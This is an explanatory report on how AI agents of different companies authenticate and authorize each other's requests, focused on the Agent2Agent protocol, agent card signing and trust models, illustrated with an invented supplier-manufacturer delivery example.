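# Trust decisions between federated AI agents that rely on external lookups

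## How do AI agents of different organisations ask each other for work?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as a web search, a database query or a booking system. Many companies run agents for their own staff, and some now also let them exchange tasks with other companies' agents. For example, a buyer's agent can send an order to a seller's agent without a person relaying it. The agent that receives a task has to establish who sent it and whether the sender is allowed to request it. It usually does this through an external lookup, a query to a source outside the agent, such as a published description of the sender or a list of approved partners.

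Unlike a chatbot that answers once, an agent works in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, divides this loop into planning, acting and observing. The model plans how to make progress, the surrounding software turns the plan into an action, and the result goes back to the model, which plans again. Those results include anything other agents send. A message from a peer (another agent that is neither the agent's user nor its operator) can therefore change what the model does next, even if nobody at the receiving company reads it.

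### How a task travels

Before 2025, engineers who wanted two companies' agents to work together generally had to write code just for that pair. Google released the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) in April 2025 to replace this code with an open standard, and later gave it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open software projects. The first stable version, 1.0, came out in March 2026, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026).

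*A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), written for software developers, explains the standard in terms of four basic objects. An agent card describes an agent. A task is the unit of work, with its own identifier and history. A message carries text, files or structured data between the two sides, and an artifact is whatever the task produced. The agent that asks for the work is the client, and the agent that does it is the server. The same agent can be a client in one exchange and a server in the next.

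In a typical exchange, the client fetches the server's card, finds a skill that fits the job and sends a message. The server may answer a small request directly. For anything longer, it opens a task and reports its state as the work proceeds. A task can pause while the server waits for more information or a further credential, and it ends as completed, failed, canceled or rejected. The rejected state gives the server a formal way to turn work down, but Cano Gabarda of Red Hat (2025) points out in *How to Enhance Agent2Agent (A2A) Security* that A2A does not define how a server must authorize a request, and leaves that to whoever runs the server.

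Neither side can see the other's internal workings. Under A2A, the client sees the server's card, a task identifier and a series of states, but not the server's tools, memory, model or plan. The server sees the client's message and the credentials that came with it, but not the instructions that led the client to send them.

An A2A agent publishes its name, skills, address and login requirements in an agent card, which is a file in JSON, a text format that programs can read. The card normally sits at a fixed path on the publisher's web domain, so any agent that knows the domain can find it. Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, count fourteen fields in version 1.0, of which eight are compulsory; login requirements and signatures are optional. Ordinary software parses some fields, such as the address, but the description and the list of skills contain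 free prose, which the reading agent feeds to its language model. The publisher writes every field of the card, which Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a technical reference for the format, defines as a "self-describing manifest".

Delegation between different companies' agents seems to be real but new, and it is hard to tell how much work already moves this way. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports production use in supply chains, financial services, insurance and IT operations, but the Foundation hosts the project, and the 150 in the title is the number of supporting organisations, not of tasks. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues probed 36.1 million web domains for cards and found 310 valid ones. There are at least that many, since the probe would have missed any card in a private registry or behind a company's firewall.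 But Reid and colleagues, who consulted insurers, financial firms, online marketplaces and startups, also found in mid-2026 that companies rarely set out to build systems of connected agents, and that the agents they exposed to outsiders had narrow jobs and strict limits.

### What changes when nobody administers both agents

Inside one company, an administrator can give every agent an identity, set its permissions, read its logs and switch it off. Systems under such common control form a security domain. A request from another company's agent comes from outside that domain, so the receiving company's administrator has none of these powers over the sender.

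Reid and colleagues classify deployments by how much governance their agents share. Where one organisation governs every agent, agents can trust each other because they know where each one came from. Where several organisations have agreed on shared rules, trust depends on that agreement. This second case is a federation, in which organisations keep control of their own agents but accept some of each other's credentials. On the open internet there may be no agreement, and an agent has to verify a counterparty or do without trust.

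A company can enter the middle case, or the open one, without noticing. Reid and colleagues warn about systems that a company built assuming they would interact with a person. If a supplier's clerk starts using an agent to answer messages, the company's agent is dealing with software that the company does not govern, and the company's records may not show the change.

The practical difficulty is the lack of an authority that both sides accept. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Seven Security Challenges in Cross-domain Multi-agent LLM Systems* that without one, agents cannot easily verify each other's identities or credentials, which leaves room for impersonation. A sender can put any name in a message, so the receiver needs a party it trusts to confirm that name. The paper surveys security problems and does not measure how often impersonation happens.

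Companies solved a version of this problem for people long ago. An employee of one firm can log in to another firm's website through their employer's login page because the two firms set up a relationship in advance. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) explains that this method fits agents badly because it assumes a stable human identity and a login with a clear beginning and end. Agents can start further agents on demand, gain new capabilities halfway through a session, and act through chains that cross four or five organisational or technical boundaries. The paper lists existing standards that could serve as building blocks and concludes that nobody has yet combined them into a workable specification.

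Official guidance has started with the easier case of agents within an enterprise, where the organisation has more control over the agents and the systems they reach. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), proposes a project on these agents and leaves external agents from untrusted sources for possible later work.

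### The checks and what they are called

Authentication establishes who sent a request. NIST describes it as "verifying the identity of a user, process, or device", which is broad enough to cover software agents. Authorization establishes what that sender is entitled to request. An authenticated sender often lacks authorization for a particular request. For example, a bank that knows who its customer is will still refuse to let them access someone else's account.

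Agents mostly rely on digital signatures for authentication. The sender uses a private key, which it keeps secret, to compute a signature over a message. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that message. A signature does not show that the message is new. NIST's *Glossary* for digital identity notes that signatures give no protection against replay, in which an attacker captures a genuine message and sends it again.

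A public key is useful only to someone who knows whose it is. An organisation called a certificate authority vouches for a key by signing a certificate, which states that the key belongs to a particular holder. Certificates normally have an expiry date.

An access token shows what the sender of a request may do, for instance read orders but not change them. An authorization server issues the token, and the sender attaches it to the request. Many tokens work for whoever holds them, so a thief can use a stolen one until it expires. Booth and colleagues list OAuth, the most common standard for issuing access tokens, among the candidates for managing what agents may do.

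An allowlist is a stored list of the peers whose requests an agent may accept. Someone at the receiving organisation decides who goes on it. Revocation means withdrawing a credential or permission before it expires, for example because someone has stolen a private key or a contract has ended. It works only if the parties who rely on the credential find out, so issuers publish records that others can check.

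### Alder and Birch

In this invented example, a company called Birch supplies parts to a manufacturer called Alder. Alder runs an agent that manages incoming deliveries. The agent receives a request, sent in the name of Birch's agent, to move a delivery to another warehouse.

Suppliers make such requests every day, but a thief who wanted the parts might make the same one. If Alder's agent accepts, it changes the booking and the goods go to the destination given in the message. IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?* describes a similar case, in which a retailer's order agent places orders with the agents of outside suppliers.

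Alder's agent makes four lookups before it answers. In this example, a certificate authority that neither company runs issued the certificate for Birch's key.

| Lookup | What it should settle | Who controls the source |
|---|---|---|
| Birch's published card | Which agent Birch runs, at what address and with what skills | Birch |
| Birch's signing key | Whether Birch's agent signed this message | Birch |
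| Alder's allowlist | Whether Alder takes delivery changes from Birch | Alder |
| The revocation record | Whether Birch's certificate is still good | The certificate authority |

Alder controls one of the four sources. The card and the key are also less independent of each other than the table might suggest. The second part of Ghumare's guide shows a signed card that contains the address from which a verifier fetches the key. If Birch keeps both on its own web domain, an intruder who takes over the domain can replace them with a matching pair. Even when a signature is valid, Alder still needs its allowlist to determine whether it wants to deal with the organisation behind the key. An entry for "Birch" helps only if the earlier lookups have correctly identified the sender as Birch.

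*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a proposed design for agents that work across organisations, describes a similar series of checks for a request between two companies. The receiving company verifies the signature, the certificate's issuer and the expiry date, then checks that it has not itself revoked the sending company. Each company issues certificates to its own agents, so no outside authority is involved. Alder could therefore cut Birch off at once without asking anyone. However, this would block all of Birch's agents, and Alder would first have to learn that something was wrong at Birch.

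The design also shows why a verified identity is not enough for a request to be accepted. In its worked example, the receiving company's policy lets outside requests read its records but never change them. Birch's request to move a delivery would fail under that rule even with a valid signature, because it changes a record. Alder allows such changes, which is convenient for both firms but makes Alder more dependent on its four lookups.

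### Three ways a lookup can mislead

A lookup can return a false answer. Alder's agent might fetch a card from a domain whose name differs from Birch's by one letter, and everything on it, including the key, would belong to an impostor. Birch itself could also publish a correctly signed card that exaggerates what its agent can do. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues stress that a card's claims may be untrue even when its signature shows where it came from and that nobody has altered it. Asking the same source again does not help, so Alder needs another source that neither the impostor nor Birch controls.

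An answer can also be out of date. Suppose Alder's purchasing department ends the contract with Birch, but the copy of the allowlist that the agent reads still includes Birch. The entry was correct when someone wrote it and nobody has tampered with it, but the agent can't tell from the entry alone that the facts have changed. Staleness is how far a stored copy lags behind the facts. Operators accept some staleness because a stored copy is quicker to read than the original and remains available when the original's server is down. Stored copies of Birch's card, its key or the revocation record can also be stale.

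The hardest case to see is an answer that is true and current when the agent reads it but changes before the agent acts. Engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use race, or TOCTOU. Suppose Alder's agent completes its four lookups and gets four correct answers. It then looks for space at the other warehouse and waits for the carrier to reply. In the meantime, Birch discovers that someone has stolen its key, and the certificate authority revokes the certificate. Alder's agent still moves the delivery. To catch the change, it would have had to check the revocation record again when it changed the booking. A fresher copy at the first check would have made no difference, because the record was correct at that point.

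## What must an agent settle before it accepts a goal from a peer?

Even if all four of Alder's lookups return true answers and nothing changes before its agent acts, the agent still has to decide whether to move the delivery. Whether it "trusts" Birch is at least five separate questions, and a yes to one does not settle the others.

### Five questions inside one word

A valid signature shows which agent is asking, but not on whose behalf. When Birch's agent asks to move the delivery, the instruction may have come from Birch's shipping manager or from another company's agent that plans transport for Birch.

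Even if the shipping manager made the request, Alder still has to determine whether the rules permit the action. Alder might let Birch move deliveries between Alder's own warehouses but not to any other address, and Birch might let its manager redirect small shipments but not large ones.

Even when a request is permitted and Birch's agent holds the right key, the agent may be running a different model or different instructions from the ones Birch described to Alder. Attestation, which is signed evidence of what an agent is running, addresses this problem. But an agent running the right software can still pass on a bad request. If someone sends Birch's agent a forged email about a flooded warehouse, the agent may ask Alder to divert the parts, and the request would pass every check so far.

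The agent must still judge the goal itself. If Alder's factory needs the parts at the original warehouse tomorrow, its agent should turn down the request, whoever sent it, or ask a person. If Alder's own records show that the original warehouse has closed for repairs, sending the parts elsewhere may be sensible, even if Alder can't tell which of Birch's employees thought of it.

### Choosing a worker and accepting a job

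Both agents in an exchange make a decision. The client, which hands out the work, needs evidence that the peer it chooses can and will do the job. The server, which receives the work, needs to know whether the client may ask for it and whether the result is acceptable. Evidence for one decision may be useless for the other. For example, the skills listed on an agent card help a client choose a server but don't help the server decide whether to do what the client wants.

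*The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) describes an early design for sharing work among computers through "mutual selection", in which the computer offering a task and the computer taking it on each choose the other. In a simulated network for tracking vehicles, some computers had processing power but no sensors, while others had sensors but little processing power. A computer with a task, called the manager, announced it with a deadline and the conditions a bidder had to meet. The sensor computers ranked the announcements by distance and bid to the nearest manager to reduce communication problems. The manager then chose among the bids to get several types of sensor spread across its area.

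A computer in the Contract Net accepts work because it meets the conditions, has spare capacity and ranks the task above the others on offer. It does not check whether the manager has the right to assign the task. This was reasonable for computers cooperating on a single problem, but Alder and Birch are separate businesses.

The agent language of the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), an international standards body, had a separate message for refusal. FIPA (2002) defines agreeing as telling the sender that the receiver intends to perform the action, perhaps once some condition holds. Refusing means denying that the action is feasible for the receiver and giving a reason, such as the sender's "insufficient privilege". In the standard's example, an agent refuses to book a flight because the customer's account lacks the funds. Agreement doesn't guarantee success, since FIPA's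 request protocol (2002) lets an agent report failure after it has agreed.

The formal conditions for sending a request concern only the sender's beliefs, such as that the receiver is the one who would perform the action, and don't require the sender to have a right to ask. Authority matters only when the receiver looks for reasons to refuse, and the definition of refusal includes no method for establishing that authority.

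*Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* (Falcone and Castelfranchi, 1999) describes each agent's role. In delegation, an agent includes another agent's action in its own plan. In adoption, the other agent takes on a goal "since and for so long as" it is the first agent's goal. If Birch gives up its plan to move the delivery, Alder no longer has that reason to move it, so Alder needs a way to learn that Birch's plan has changed.

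When a client delegates a goal and a contractor adopts it, they form a contract. Before they agree, the client wants a result, believes the contractor can produce it, and prefers to get it that way. The contractor also believes it can produce the result. Afterwards, both know all this and know that the contractor has committed itself. The contractor accepts because it is able to do the work and the client has the goal. As in the Contract Net, its decision doesn't depend on whether the client is entitled to ask.

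The theory is more useful for deciding how literally a contractor should take a request. Birch might ask Alder to change a particular booking, which Alder can check against a rule, or to make sure the parts are safe by Friday. Falcone and Castelfranchi call the second kind of request "open delegation" because the contractor has to choose the plan. An open request is harder to authorize in advance because the actions are not yet known when it arrives.

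A contractor can also help in ways that depart from the request. In "critical help" it achieves the result by other means, as when Alder's agent protects the parts without moving them. In "hyper-critical help" it serves one of the client's interests that the client overlooked, and may not do what the client asked at all. An agent can therefore cooperate by declining a request. However, the paper notes that an agent with more initiative is less likely to do exactly what its client expected. The paper also excludes cases in which the contractor has goals of its own, which is the normal situation between two companies.

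The sender's decision received a fuller treatment from Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*. They treat trust as a set of beliefs about the other party, including its competence, willingness and persistence. They then calculate a degree of trust by multiplying the strength of three beliefs, on the assumption that these are independent:

degree of trust = opportunity × ability × will do it

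The last term is itself the product of two beliefs, that the other party intends to act and that it will persist.

The separate terms matter because the same overall score can call for different responses. Suppose Birch is comparing two carriers. It rates the first at 0.5 for opportunity, because of a likely road closure, and 0.9 for ability and willingness. It rates the second at 0.9 for opportunity and ability but 0.5 for willingness. Both sets of ratings multiply to about 0.41. Birch could avoid the closure by choosing another day, but that wouldn't make the second carrier more willing.

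Castelfranchi and Falcone add that an agent may set a limit on acceptable damage and refuse any action that could exceed it, however unlikely that is. They also think an agent should stop gathering evidence when more would not be worth the effort, which applies to lookups that take time. Alder can use both ideas. The formula is less useful to Alder, which needs to know whether it should move the delivery, because a high score only gives Birch reason to expect that Alder probably will.

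### Authority as something to prove

Computer security research started from the receiver's side. *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) summed up authentication as "Who said this?" and authorization as "Who is trusted to access this?" In its model, a principal is anything that can make a statement, such as a person, a machine or a key. A guard program works out which principal is responsible for a request, then checks whether the access list allows that principal to perform the operation.

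The guard relies on a relation called "speaks for". A speaks for B if the guard may treat anything A says as though B had said it. The relation can be chained, so if a key speaks for Birch's agent and the agent speaks for Birch, the guard may treat a message signed with the key as Birch's. This holds only until the first link in the chain expires.

An agent can act on a person's behalf only if the person grants it the authority and the agent accepts it. If Birch's agent merely reports that the manager wants the delivery moved, it is quoting, and Lampson and colleagues point out that whoever quotes may be mistaken or lying. If the manager has delegated authority to the agent, Alder could then list "the agent acting for the manager" as a separate principal, with different permissions from the agent alone. In the system Lampson and colleagues built, delegations expired after a short time, for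 example 30 minutes, unless the person's side renewed them.

The same theory covers which program a machine is running. The machine computes a short fingerprint of the program and includes it in its statements. A receiver that relies on the machine to run a program must also rely on it to report correctly which program it is, so the fingerprint moves the trust from the program to the machine.

Under this theory, an agent accepts a request if it can prove that the request comes from a principal on the list. A foolish request can pass this test too. If a forged email misleads Birch's agent, the agent's signature still speaks for Birch. Lampson and colleagues mention a weaker version of this relation that covers only certain statements, such as requests to read a file, which would limit the damage.

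*Decentralized Trust Management* (Blaze, Feigenbaum and Lacy, 1996) argues that an identity certificate doesn't settle what the receiver needs to know, which is "can we trust this public key for this purpose?" The receiver still has to extract a name from the certificate, look up what that name may do and compare the request with local policy. The paper argues that a mistake in matching names to actions can be as dangerous as one in matching keys to names, and that certificates don't help prevent the first kind of mistake.

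PolicyMaker attaches a key directly to a description of the actions for which the receiver will accept its signature, without tying the key to a name. One key might authorize purchases of up to $500 alone and up to $5,000 with a second signature. The receiver submits the request, the credentials and its own policy, and PolicyMaker looks for a chain from the policy to the key in which every condition holds. It returns yes, no, or further restrictions that would make the request acceptable. Each receiver also decides which certifiers to believe, and may demand a more reliable one for a large transaction.

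Alder could write a rule that allows requests signed with Birch's key to move deliveries between Alder's warehouses, and requires a second key above a certain value. A request to send the parts to a rented shed would then fail even with a genuine signature. Rules like this can cover only the part of the question about the goal that someone at Alder foresaw. They would probably not account for a factory that happens to need the parts tomorrow.

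In PolicyMaker, each credential can only add to what a peer may do, so no credential can take a permission away. In simple uses, the application itself has to find out whether anyone has revoked a certificate.

### Six grounds for trusting a stranger

An agent that meets an unknown peer may have no contract or access list to start from. In 2025 Hu and Rong compared six bases for trust between agents. *Trust Without Trusting* (2026) lists them as brief, claim, proof, stake, reputation and constraint. They apply to Alder roughly as follows.

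| Basis | What Alder relies on | Strength | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | A signed credential about Birch's agent, perhaps from a trade body | Alder can check who vouched for the agent | The issuer may be careless, or the facts may change |
| Claim | Birch's description of its own agent | It is cheap, and any stranger can supply one | Birch can write whatever it likes |
| Proof | Cryptographic evidence, such as an attestation | Alder need not take Birch's word for the fact in question | It covers that fact and nothing else |
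| Stake | A deposit that Birch loses if it misbehaves | Birch has something to lose | The gain may exceed the deposit, or nobody can judge the case |
| Reputation | A record of Birch's past dealings | It reflects conduct | Birch can build a record on easy cases, and newcomers have none |
| Constraint | Limits on what any request from Birch can do | It caps the damage if Alder misjudges Birch | Harmful requests within the limits succeed, and useful ones outside them fail |

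Reputation is probably the easiest of these to misread. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) treats reputation as an agent's public history and uses "trust" for the private threshold a delegator sets for a particular task. A good history may not meet the threshold for a high-stakes task, especially since an agent can inflate its record by taking only simple, low-risk work. The paper is about choosing a worker, but Alder is deciding whether to accept a goal from Birch, so it would need a record of whether Birch's past requests were honest.

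Some designs combine several bases for trust, depending on what is at stake. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examines ERC-8004, a blockchain protocol for trust between agents that don't know each other. ERC-8004 relies on client feedback for minor tasks. For major ones, it adds stronger checks, such as attestation or having others stake a deposit and repeat the work. These checks mostly help show whether an agent did a job properly. Repeating the computation of Birch's agent might show that it produced the request correctly from its inputs, but those inputs would still include the forged email.

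There is little experience on which to rank the six. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026), a survey of the blockchain-based versions, finds that most work consists of local protocols, proposed architectures and isolated prototypes. Constraint has one practical advantage for a receiver, because Alder can impose it without Birch's cooperation. The other five need evidence or money from Birch, or information from someone who has dealt with it.

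### Does knowing who asked settle whether to comply?

Much current work on agents concerns identity, but some writers think it doesn't address the harder problem of deciding which requests to allow. Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, accepts that the web's new identity layer will show who is knocking, but warns that it "won't tell you whether to open the door". Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, argues similarly that knowing which software sent a request reveals very little about whether to authorize it.

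An agent needs more than proof of a peer's identity before it accepts a goal. Suppose Birch's agent sends Alder two requests with the same key, one to move parts to Alder's second warehouse and the other to leave them in an unfamiliar yard. The evidence of identity is the same for both, so Alder needs some other basis for accepting one and refusing the other. A known peer may also use its real authority on behalf of someone who lacks it, which security engineers call the confused deputy problem.

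The usual reply is that without identity, Alder has nothing to attach a permission or a penalty to. An allowlist needs entries, and a revocation has to specify which credential it withdraws. Reputations are useless if an agent with a bad one can return under a new name. Flanagan considers liability perhaps the most compelling reason to identify agents, because someone has to work out who bears the loss when an agent exceeds its instructions.

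This reply is right about accountability but overstates what permission requires. In PolicyMaker, a permission can belong to a key whose owner remains anonymous. Blaze and colleagues give the example of an electronic election, which must confirm that a person is a registered voter without identifying them. Flanagan likewise notes that an agent can prove its authority without revealing who granted it. So permission requires something the receiver can recognise again, but not necessarily a name. If Alder wants compensation for lost parts, however, it has to trace the key to a company that can pay, or hold a large enough deposit in advance.

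More identification also puts privacy at risk. Flanagan worries that the information agents exchange to establish trust could let different services link a person's activities. An agent's instructions for booking a flight might reveal a medical condition and a job interview that the traveller has kept from an employer. A receiver that asks for everything about the person behind a request would collect far more than it needs to authorize a booking.

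Judging a request by its intent is difficult because Alder cannot observe what Birch intends, and any purpose stated in the message is another claim by the sender. Alder's agent can compare the requested outcome with facts from other sources, such as who owns the destination and when the factory needs the parts. Ordinary code can make some of these comparisons. Others require the language model's judgement, and only experiments can show how reliably models refuse bad goals from peers.

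How much Alder should verify depends on what it could lose. If it can easily reverse the move, a verified key and a list of permitted warehouses may be enough. If it might never recover the parts, someone at Alder should probably call Birch first, using a phone number from Alder's own records.

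## How does the Agent2Agent protocol show who is calling?

Alder can apply its rules about Birch only if it can tell that a request comes from Birch. Under A2A, Alder identifies Birch by a credential sent with the request, such as an access token, and not by anything in the message. The protocol specifies where the credential goes and requires the receiver to check it, but does not specify how Birch gets a credential or what Alder should allow Birch to do with it.

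### From Google's launch to a shared home

Google announced A2A on 9 April 2025 and donated it to the Linux Foundation on 23 June, according to Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026). IBM's Agent Communication Protocol merged into A2A in August 2025, and version 1.0 of A2A followed in March 2026. On 17 August 2026, the Agentic AI Foundation announced that it was taking over A2A. The Linux Foundation set up this body in December 2025, and it also hosts the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools and data.

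Version 0.3, from July 2025, had a field for signatures on agent cards, but Ghumare notes that only version 1.0 settled how to produce and check them. Developers could not all switch at once, because the project's JavaScript toolkit didn't reach 1.0 until 22 July 2026, four months after the standard. A server treats any request that doesn't state a version as 0.3.

### One request, step by step

The A2A Protocol Working Group's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* uses "must" for requirements, "should" for recommendations and "may" for options. In the delivery example, Birch's agent is the client because it is asking for work, and Alder's agent is the server. The exchange therefore begins with Alder's card, not Birch's.

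Birch's agent fetches that card over an encrypted connection, which A2A requires in production. As the connection opens, Alder's server presents a certificate for its web domain. Birch's agent should check the certificate against the certificate authorities it trusts to confirm that it has reached Alder's domain. A2A only recommends this check, but most web software does it by default.

The card may list one or more ways to log in. A2A takes all of them from ordinary web security.

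| Scheme | What the client provides | What a successful check shows |
|---|---|---|
| API key | A secret string | The client has the string |
| HTTP authentication | A password or token | The client has the password or token |
| OAuth 2.0 | A token from an authorization server | The authorization server issued the token, with certain permissions |
| OpenID Connect | A token from a login provider | The provider authenticated the user it names |
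| Mutual TLS | A certificate, with proof of the matching private key | The client holds the private key for that certificate |

With mutual TLS, the private key never leaves Birch, whereas the other schemes usually involve sending something a thief could copy and reuse. A card can also set different requirements for different skills, so Alder could accept an API key from agents that track deliveries and require mutual TLS from agents that move them.

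Birch's agent now needs a credential, and A2A does not define how it gets one. Alder might issue an API key when the two firms sign their contract, or both might use an authorization server. NVIDIA's *Agent-to-Agent (A2A) Authentication for NeMo Agent Toolkit* describes a setup with an authorization server, which authenticates a user and issues a token that the A2A server then validates. OAuth also lets a program obtain a token in its own name, without anyone logging in. A2A accepts both kinds of token, but Alder can identify the Birch employee only if the token came from a user login, because a program's own token identifies only Birch's software.

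Alder's staff establish Birch's identity when they issue an API key. If they give the key to a caller who falsely claims to work for Birch, every later check of that key will succeed.

Birch's agent sends the credential in the HTTP header of every web request, which is separate from the message. Alder must not publish credentials for its agent in its card, as Red Hat points out. Because authentication uses the header, a message that begins "This is Birch's shipping manager" doesn't prove who sent it, although Alder's language model will still read it. The message's field for the sender's role can also be misleading, because A2A labels every message from client to server "user", even if no person was involved.

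Alder's server must authenticate each request and should return a suitable error if the credential is missing or wrong. It must then check whether the client has permission for the operation. The specification lets each operator decide what to consider, such as the skill requested, the action or the permissions in an OAuth token. An operator could meet the requirement to check permissions with a policy that lets every authenticated client do everything.

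The server must also check permission when a client asks to read, list or cancel a task. Knowing a task's identifier should not be enough to see the task. Ghumare adds that a server should give the same answer for a task that does not exist and a task that the client is not allowed to see. Otherwise, a stranger could try identifiers and learn which ones are real.

### Logins after the first request

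A2A lets companies avoid showing strangers everything their agents can do. They can publish a short card for everyone and provide an extended one, which the server must send only to clients it has authenticated. Alder's public card might mention only delivery tracking, while the extended card it shows Birch also lists a skill for changing deliveries. The server may send different versions of the extended card to different clients, so two partners can hold different but genuine descriptions of the same agent.

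An agent may also discover partway through a job that it needs another credential. Suppose the carrier will redirect the parts only with approval from Birch's account. Alder's agent pauses the task, marks it as requiring authorization and explains what it needs. Birch's agent can approve, refuse, or pass the request to whoever gave it the job. If that was another agent, it can pass the request on in the same way, until it reaches someone who can answer.

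The specification recommends sending the credential straight to the agent that needs it rather than back through the chain, where every agent along the way could read it. If the companies agree to pass it through the chain, it should work only for the agent that asked for it, and they should encrypt it if it contains sensitive information. Ghumare adds that pausing a task does not authorize anything, and that an agent must not assume a credential obtained during one pause covers later messages about the same task.

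Alder's agent may resume work as soon as it has the credential, without another message from Birch's agent. Birch's agent should therefore ask for updates or keep checking the task. Otherwise, it may not find out that work has resumed.

For long jobs, Birch can give Alder an address to which Alder's server sends updates. Alder is then the caller, and Birch has to establish who it is. Birch supplies credentials in advance, Alder must include them in each update, and Birch must check them. Ghumare recommends a separate secret for each such arrangement, which limits the damage if one leaks.

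### Can an A2A server accept anonymous callers?

The specification requires a server to authenticate every request "based on the provided credentials and its declared authentication requirements". The server declares those requirements in its card, which may omit both the list of login schemes and the requirement to use one. If Alder's card requires mutual TLS, Alder must reject any client without a valid certificate. If the card requires nothing, Alder has no declared requirement to enforce, so it seems that it can serve anonymous callers and still comply. This would suit an agent that gives out public weather forecasts.

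A stricter reading is possible, in which every server must identify its callers but the card need not explain how. Two firms that have exchanged keys privately could work this way, but a new client would not know what to send. The wording fits the first reading better. It is not a mistake introduced in version 1.0, because Google's 2025 version already included the duty to authenticate every request. Either way, Alder's insurer cannot tell from "we use A2A" whether Alder's agent knows who its callers are.

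The requirement can also get lost through a naming mistake. The field that states it is named `securityRequirements` in the specification's list of fields but `security` in the sample card, and software should ignore fields it does not recognise. A company that copied the sample could therefore publish a card that describes a login scheme but, to software that follows the list strictly, doesn't require anyone to use it.

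The main rules are as follows.

| Subject | Must | Should | May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection | Encrypt it in real use | Client checks the server's certificate | |
| Login schemes | Server makes a card available | | Server lists schemes and requirements in the card |
| Authentication | Server authenticates every request against its declared requirements | Server explains what is missing when it refuses | |
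| Authorization | Server checks permission for every operation | Operator documents the rules | Server considers skills, actions, data policies or OAuth permissions |
| Card signature | A client that verifies follows the set procedure and never uses an expired or revoked key | Client verifies at least one signature before trusting a card | Server signs its card |

MCP's June 2025 specification also made authorization optional, but it recommended a single method, based on OAuth, for tools that agents reach over the web. The client has to name the server it wants a token for, and that server must reject tokens issued for any other server and must not pass the client's token to another service. These rules prevent a dishonest tool provider from using a customer's token elsewhere. Alder could adopt the same rules by choosing OAuth for its A2A server, but A2A doesn't require it to. MCP's single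 method is easier to apply consistently, while A2A's choice of schemes suits companies that already have a login system. In both protocols, the server still has to decide what a client with a valid token may do.

### How a company signs its card

So far, Birch's agent has relied on the encrypted connection to get Alder's card intact. But it may also get the card from a directory or a stored copy. If Alder signs the card, Birch's agent can detect changes wherever the copy came from. Section 8.4 of the specification describes the procedure.

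A signature covers an exact sequence of characters, but the same JSON content can be written in many ways, such as with different field orders or spacing. Alder's software therefore has to convert the card to a standard form before signing it.

The software first leaves out the `signatures` field, since a signature can't cover itself. It keeps all required fields, along with any optional fields that Alder set explicitly, even to their default value. It then applies RFC 8785, a published method for writing the same data as JSON in only one way. This method sorts the fields, removes unnecessary spaces and fixes how numbers and text appear.

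Here is part of an invented card for Alder's agent:

```
{
  "name": "Alder deliveries",
  "description": "Moves deliveries between Alder's warehouses",
  "capabilities": { "streaming": false }
}
```

In standard form it becomes a single line:

```
{"capabilities":{"streaming":false},"description":"Moves deliveries between Alder's warehouses","name":"Alder deliveries"}
```

Alder's software next writes a header in the format of JSON Web Signature, a standard for signing data. The header must name the signing algorithm and give an identifier for the key. It may also give a web address where others can fetch the public key. The software signs the header and the card together, so nobody can swap the key identifier without invalidating the signature. It then adds the result to the card's `signatures` field. A card can have several signatures, which helps when Alder is replacing an old key.

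To verify the card, Birch's software reads the key identifier and gets the public key, either from the address in the header or from its own store of trusted keys. It then removes the signatures from the card, puts the card into standard form and checks the signature against the result.

Small numbers show why a changed field makes this fail. In RSA, one of the methods Alder could use, the software first condenses the header and card into a number called a digest. Suppose the digest is 8, and Alder's private key tells it to raise the digest to the power 7 and keep the remainder after dividing by 33:

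8⁷ = 2,097,152, which leaves a remainder of 2

The signature is 2. Alder's public key tells Birch to raise the signature to the power 3 and again keep the remainder after dividing by 33:

2³ = 8, which leaves a remainder of 8

This matches the digest that Birch calculates from the card, so the signature is valid. If somebody changes only the description, to "Moves deliveries to any address", Birch calculates a new digest, say 21. The signature still gives 8, so verification fails. Making a signature that gives 21 would take Alder's private key. Anyone could work out the private key from numbers this small, but real keys are hundreds of digits long.

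If somebody only reorders the fields or adds spaces, the standard form stays the same and the card still passes. But a genuine card can fail if the two companies' programs produce different standard forms. The detailed rules keep `"streaming":false` in this example because Alder set it explicitly. In the shorter list of verification steps, the client simply removes fields with default values. A program that followed that list literally would drop the field and reject an unaltered card. Developers can reduce this risk by using the signing functions in the project's toolkits, which Ghumare describes for Python and JavaScript.

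Signing a card does not help a client that never checks the signature. In AG2, a toolkit for building agents, a developer has to turn on signing on the server and verification on the client separately. AG2's *Card Signing* explains that someone who can alter a card could redirect the client to another address or remove a login requirement. The same person could delete the signature, and the card would still be valid under A2A. Birch is therefore protected only if its software refuses an unsigned card from Alder.

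### What a valid signature leaves open

An impostor can also sign a card with a key it publishes on its own web domain. Birch's software would verify the signature, but that would show only that whoever controls the key signed the card.

A signature can therefore show that a card comes from "the claimed provider", as the specification claims, only if Birch already knows which key or domain belongs to Alder. Birch may keep a store of trusted keys, but it has to decide which keys to put there. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, a software vendor's guide, says operators also need a policy on which algorithms to allow and what to do when someone revokes a key or card.

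A card's signature identifies a key, but someone still has to connect that key to a company. The Linux Foundation and Google therefore overstate what signed cards do when they promote them as a form of "cryptographic identity verification". Ghumare, writing for the Agentic AI Foundation, says more carefully that signing protects the card's integrity but does not settle identity.

A signature doesn't prove the card's claims are true either, though it would make it hard for Alder to deny having made them. A card that Alder has replaced can still have a valid signature, because the header doesn't have to include an expiry date.

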